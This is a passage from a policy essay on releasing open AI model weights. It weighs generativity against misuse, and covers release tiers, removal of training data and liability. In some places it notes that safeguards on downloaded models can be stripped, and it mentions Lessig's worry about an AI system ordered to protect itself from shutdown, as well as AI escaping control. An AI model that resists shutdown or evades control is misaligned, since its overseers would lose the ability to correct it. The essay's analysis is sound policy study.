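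These incidents involved companies that mainly sell access to closed models, so they don't directly measure what open ones add. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open models trail the best models by about three months on average. This short gap supports the case for release, because blocking one model achieves little if attackers can soon get a similar one elsewhere. But it also supports the case against, since defenders have only about three months to prepare before anyone can use the same capabilities without supervision.

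Another difficulty is that if analysts use existing open models as the baseline for each new one, every release may seem to add little risk, even while the total risk grows a lot.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and that it covers only known kinds of threat. The second limit is awkward for anyone who combines marginal risk with Zittrain's theory, because the argument for generativity depends on good uses that nobody predicted, and there is no reason to think bad uses will be easier to predict.

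### Whether an API is generative enough

Anyone could build on Windows although it was closed software, so outsiders may not need the weights of a model to build on the model. They can write programs that use an API, usually without showing each one to the provider first. The operating system Unix also became a collaborative project even though AT&T licensed it as proprietary software. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, it helped that Unix had a small core with standard interfaces that people could extend without permission.

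Comparing an API to 1990s Windows works fairly well for software built around a model. But a program installed on a Windows PC could run without further help from Microsoft, while a program that depends on an API needs the provider's cooperation every time anyone uses it. The provider is also free to change the terms. An API can still be generative, but this dependence makes it more like Google Maps, whose central control Zittrain criticised.

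Grimmelmann and Ohm would judge the whole ecosystem, and a closed API does little harm if good open models are also available. So the case for releasing weights supports having some capable open models, but it doesn't oblige any particular company to publish its best one.

It is less clear how capable those models have to be. A Dell executive quoted by CDT thought a much smaller open model might be enough for searching a company's own information. The July letter's signatories want more capable models because they think defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'.

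### Who controls the rest of the system

Releasing weights also leaves much of the power over AI with those who already had it. Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, weights and human labour, and argue that each can be more or less open. In their account, chip designers, cloud companies and increasingly electric utilities determine who can afford to experiment with AI. Owners of large archives have similar power over training data, and major AI companies have spent $25 million to $50 million or more on licences for it. Nobel and colleagues are also among the few in this debate to cite Zittrain, in a footnote about the internet's move from an open, generative space to walled gardens.

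David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West are more sceptical still. According to Lee and colleagues, they argue that even the most open releases don't democratise AI research and development, because that work still takes computing power on the scale of a data centre.

Krikorian, who favours open weights, thinks power is moving to the software that surrounds a model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. One developer could use an open model for a nurse-advice line, and another could use the same model for a telephone scam. Krikorian warns that large AI companies are closing this layer of software and making it expensive for customers to leave. If that happens, an open model could end up like the free software locked inside a TiVo.

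These are good objections to the claim that open weights make power over AI equal, but weaker objections to the claim that they make AI generative. Very few companies could make a PC's processor or operating system either, and the PC was generative because of what everyone else could do with them. The $100 chatbot built on Llama is similar.

Still, people who build on open models depend on the companies that train them. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models generally don't see the user feedback and logs that help closed companies improve theirs. Outsiders can cheaply modify a released model, but most can't train its successor, so as the model becomes outdated, they have to wait for a company with enough computing power to release another.

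## The case against release, and proposals between open and closed

Zittrain's tolerance for abuse on PCs depended on the assumptions that misused software rarely hurts anyone physically and that narrow measures can deal with most of the harm. Critics of open weights doubt that either assumption holds for AI.

### Where weights differ from PCs

A developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. AT&T defeated the toy whistle by changing its own network, and the provider of a hosted model can likewise fix it for every customer at once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a fix to an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. They wrote the guidelines for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models.

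Nobody can recall ordinary software either, so its more important difference from open-weight models is probably whose machine needs the fix. When Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, the fix protected owners who installed it, without the attacker's cooperation. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to plan attacks has no reason to swap it for a safer version. Defenders have to strengthen the targets instead, which is feasible for software flaws but much slower for diseases.

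Programmers can propose corrections to an open-source program, and the project can merge them for everyone. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that this doesn't carry over to weights, because outsiders who lack the training data can't confidently predict how a change will affect the model. They suggest that the same difficulty may make misuse harder than it would be with a fully open model.

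Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, that skilled people can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. They judged the technical protections for open models immature. The next full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), found misuse of open models especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most harm a well-resourced group could do with it, regardless of its protections at release.

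The victims of misuse often never chose to use the model that harmed them. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bad code on PCs also harmed strangers, through botnets, but it crashed the machines of the people who ran it too, and Zittrain expected those frustrated owners to demand lockdown. People who make abusive images with an open model have no such reason to demand it. If his theory applies here at all, victims and voters would push for lockdown more than customers would, probably through legislation.

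In 2006 Zittrain gave a second reason, besides physical danger, for allowing less openness in fields such as gene splicing. He thought the good uses in those fields were easier to identify in advance, while the harmful ones were more diffuse, so there was less to gain from letting everyone experiment. Language models don't fit neatly into either category, because they are software with good uses that nobody can list, but a capable one might also help somebody make a pathogen.

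### Lessig's objection

Lawrence Lessig wrote the foreword to the paperback of Zittrain's book and founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work. He nevertheless told Transformer that open weights "create a unique kind of risk", and compared releasing them to giving away a bomb that may be impossible to defuse (*Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, undated, probably mid-2024). He was representing OpenAI whistleblowers by then, and discussed that work in June 2024 in Frazier, Lessig and Patja's *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*.

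He made the same case in The Economist that July, arguing that people must balance what they learn from weights against the danger of misuse. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes his view that "at some point, that risk is clearly too great".

Lessig calls the argument from open-source software fallacious, because nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. This is a good reply to the claim that openness always improves security. It proves less about AI, because restricting bombs doesn't sacrifice beneficial uses comparable to the spreadsheet. Lessig himself told Transformer that open models may be the only way for the developing world to get AI. He also thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that he might stop worrying if developers had kill switches built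 into chips, safeguards that users couldn't remove and better ways to control AI.

Lessig particularly feared a system ordered to protect itself from anyone trying to disable it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their guidelines because they know of no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. One of the two organisations behind the guidelines publishes open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Lessig offered no such evidence in the interview.

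He doesn't use the concept of generativity there. Zittrain addressed his 2006 article partly to Lessig, arguing that firmly opposing nearly any new control of the internet was no longer tenable. Lessig has since supported more control of AI than Zittrain has.

### Restraint for the sake of openness

The generative dilemma also gives supporters of openness a reason to accept limits. Zittrain wrote in 2006 that people who resist nearly any control of the internet should be ready to make concessions, because ignoring people's fears would lead to cruder restrictions. Extending his argument to open weights is an inference. On that reading, if investigators traced a catastrophe to an open model, that would be the watershed event, and a frightened government might then ban far more than the limits supporters could have accepted earlier.

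Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, make this argument about AI without citing Zittrain. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they warn that "one misuse could end openness altogether". They want better safeguards, stronger defences in places such as power grids and DNA-synthesis companies, and common standards for release.

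The argument assumes that early limits would be milder than late ones and would make the catastrophe less likely. The second assumption is weaker because it requires nearly every capable developer to cooperate. If one company adopts limits and its rival doesn't, a disaster involving the rival's model could still get both companies' models banned. There is also little evidence about how governments would react to such a disaster. The US government debated a ban in mid-2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), but it hadn't just faced one.

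In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that governments would ban open models after the first serious attacks. He still opposes campaigning for a ban now. He argues that people hate preparing for a disaster and overreact after one, so the campaign would use up political capital and fail.

Alexander thinks society can wait because misuse would start small. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and governments to act long before the internet collapsed. AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before it made it a thousand times as effective, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody. He admits that this sounds callous, and that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt a small attack before a huge one became possible.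 That is a serious gap in the plan, which relies on smaller attacks to give warning.

### How much time the gap gives

Alexander makes a different argument about AI that escapes human control. He puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones. If companies had closed models under control and only open ones were dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people and help them prepare.

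The latest general estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking, though the gap has narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months for a newer open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The two groups use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has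 widened again.

A lead of this length helps only if defenders use it. They could run the best closed models on important software and repair the flaws before open models can find them. A few months is enough to fix many programs, but not to replace old equipment that nobody updates. Defenders can also use the gap to estimate when a capability will become freely available and plan for it, though this doesn't make the capability any less dangerous.

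### Release according to tested risk

Some proposals would keep part of the benefit of openness. Zittrain ended his 2006 article by arguing that limits should adjust people's access to a technology without creating "new centralized gatekeepers", a test that can also be applied to these proposals.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. At present each company decides for itself. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss for further tests, then released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The same three researchers note in an opinion piece that, within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and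 Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

Under the tiers Tse and colleagues describe, a green model gets a full release, a yellow one gets a staged release or goes only to selected users, and a red one stays unpublished until a new evaluation clears it. The thresholds depend partly on how well society can absorb the harm, so a model that is too dangerous to release could become acceptable once defences improve. Models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most testing, and those well behind would get much less. Under the guidelines, developers should also review the total risk from successive releases, which addresses a weakness of judging each release by its marginal risk alone.

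Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is their example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This passes Zittrain's test fairly easily because the restriction was temporary and the company controlled only its own model. Like the red and green PC, a staged release mainly provides more time.

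The stricter versions preserve less generativity. If only approved users can ever have the weights, outsiders must again ask permission, and a user who improves the model can't freely share the result. Unlike Z.AI's voluntary approach, a government licensing agency could stop a careless company, but it would be the kind of gatekeeper that Zittrain feared.

As a middle course for PC software, Zittrain suggested public-interest "underwriters' laboratories" that would test and label code, so that people needn't rely on operating-system makers or internet providers. Several independent laboratories could do the same for AI models, and hosting sites and business customers could then avoid models that failed. Criminals would ignore the labels, though, so this arrangement can discourage a reckless release but not prevent it.

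### Removing dangerous training material

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

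The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, solving 81% of the tasks compared with K3's 33.3%. Only three months earlier, the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had placed K3 significantly below the newest closed models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so an attacker could choose that model instead.

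Other research is more encouraging. Tse and colleagues call the filtering of training data one of the most durable defences available, because users can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned. They cite studies in which filtering did not harm performance on unrelated tasks. But filtering doesn't help when a user supplies the missing information, and researchers still don't know which training material produces which abilities.

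This method may work unusually badly against hacking. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work but can also be used for cyberattacks. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It is hard to see how a model that good at programming could be bad at finding flaws in programs. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen is probably easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

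Filtering does well on the gatekeeper test because Moonshot chooses what to filter out before release, and afterwards nobody needs its approval to run or change the model. But the choice applies to everybody, so security staff lose access to the same capabilities as criminals.

### Who should pay for the harm

Liability law lets people act first and makes them pay if they cause harm, so it should suit Zittrain's argument for letting people build without permission. In 2006 he proposed that a maker's legal responsibility should grow with its control over the product. TiVo decides what its recorders run, so it should be responsible when one fails. If a PC crashes after its owner has spent two weeks installing programs, it is hard to tell whose fault it is, so the maker of an open operating system should bear less responsibility. If that maker starts screening programs, it should take on the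 same kind of responsibility as TiVo. This rule would give companies a legal reason to keep their products open.

If applied to AI, a step Zittrain doesn't take, this rule would give the provider of a hosted model more responsibility than a company that publishes weights. But TiVo and the crashed PC are examples of products failing their owners, while the main worry about weights is harm to strangers. For that kind of harm, Zittrain thought makers of open platforms deserved the lighter treatment only to the extent that the law can hold people who misuse the platforms liable. He wanted it to be easier to identify wrongdoers, though only with good cause, and warned of "more drastic means" involving gatekeepers if technology continued to guarantee anonymity.

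Two legal scholars reject special treatment for open AI. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) disputes the common assumption that an open-source label brings immunity from lawsuits. Choi traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from liability. Givers must still take reasonable care, even when their gifts greatly benefit the public.

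Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open and proprietary systems should be held to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Until January 2025 Atkinson was a lawyer at Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes unusually open models. Many of the article's complaints are about what developers do themselves, such as infringing copyright or violating privacy when they assemble training data. Zittrain's rule wouldn't excuse those acts either, since it reduces a maker's responsibility only for what other people do.

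The main disagreement is about misuse by others, and Zittrain's reasoning can support either side. He wrote that makers may design their technologies largely as they please, "but the configurations they choose then inform their duties and liabilities." A company that publishes weights chooses to give up the power to watch for abuse and correct it. That could mean it owes less after release, or equally that it owes more care before release, because it can't correct abuse afterward. Choi's standard fits the second reading. A court could ask whether the company had tested what the model could do without its safeguards, and needn't blame it for every crime later committed with the model.

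Whether the proviso holds depends on the crime. Tse and colleagues say that developers can't observe how people use downloaded weights or identify who misuses them, and that hidden marks for tracing a model are harder to maintain once the weights are public. But investigators don't always need the developer's records. Extortionists have to collect money, and people who spread fake images usually need an online account. Most users would also have to rent servers to run the largest open models, and the rental company may know who they are.

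The proviso is weakest for small models that people run at home, and for attackers in countries that won't cooperate. It also fails for a catastrophe, even if the police find the culprit, because no individual could compensate for billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. So on Zittrain's own terms, the case for lighter liability is weakest for the harms that critics of open weights fear most. Registering everyone who downloads a model wouldn't fix this, since a registered user could give copies to others.

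Liability doesn't require a central gatekeeper, but large damages could create one indirectly. If courts held Hugging Face responsible for every model on its site, it would probably vet uploads much as Apple vets apps. Small developers might not be able to get insurance, and Atkinson's safe harbour wouldn't cover a start-up that sells a modified model. Requiring only the original developers of the most capable models to test before release would put much less pressure on everyone else.
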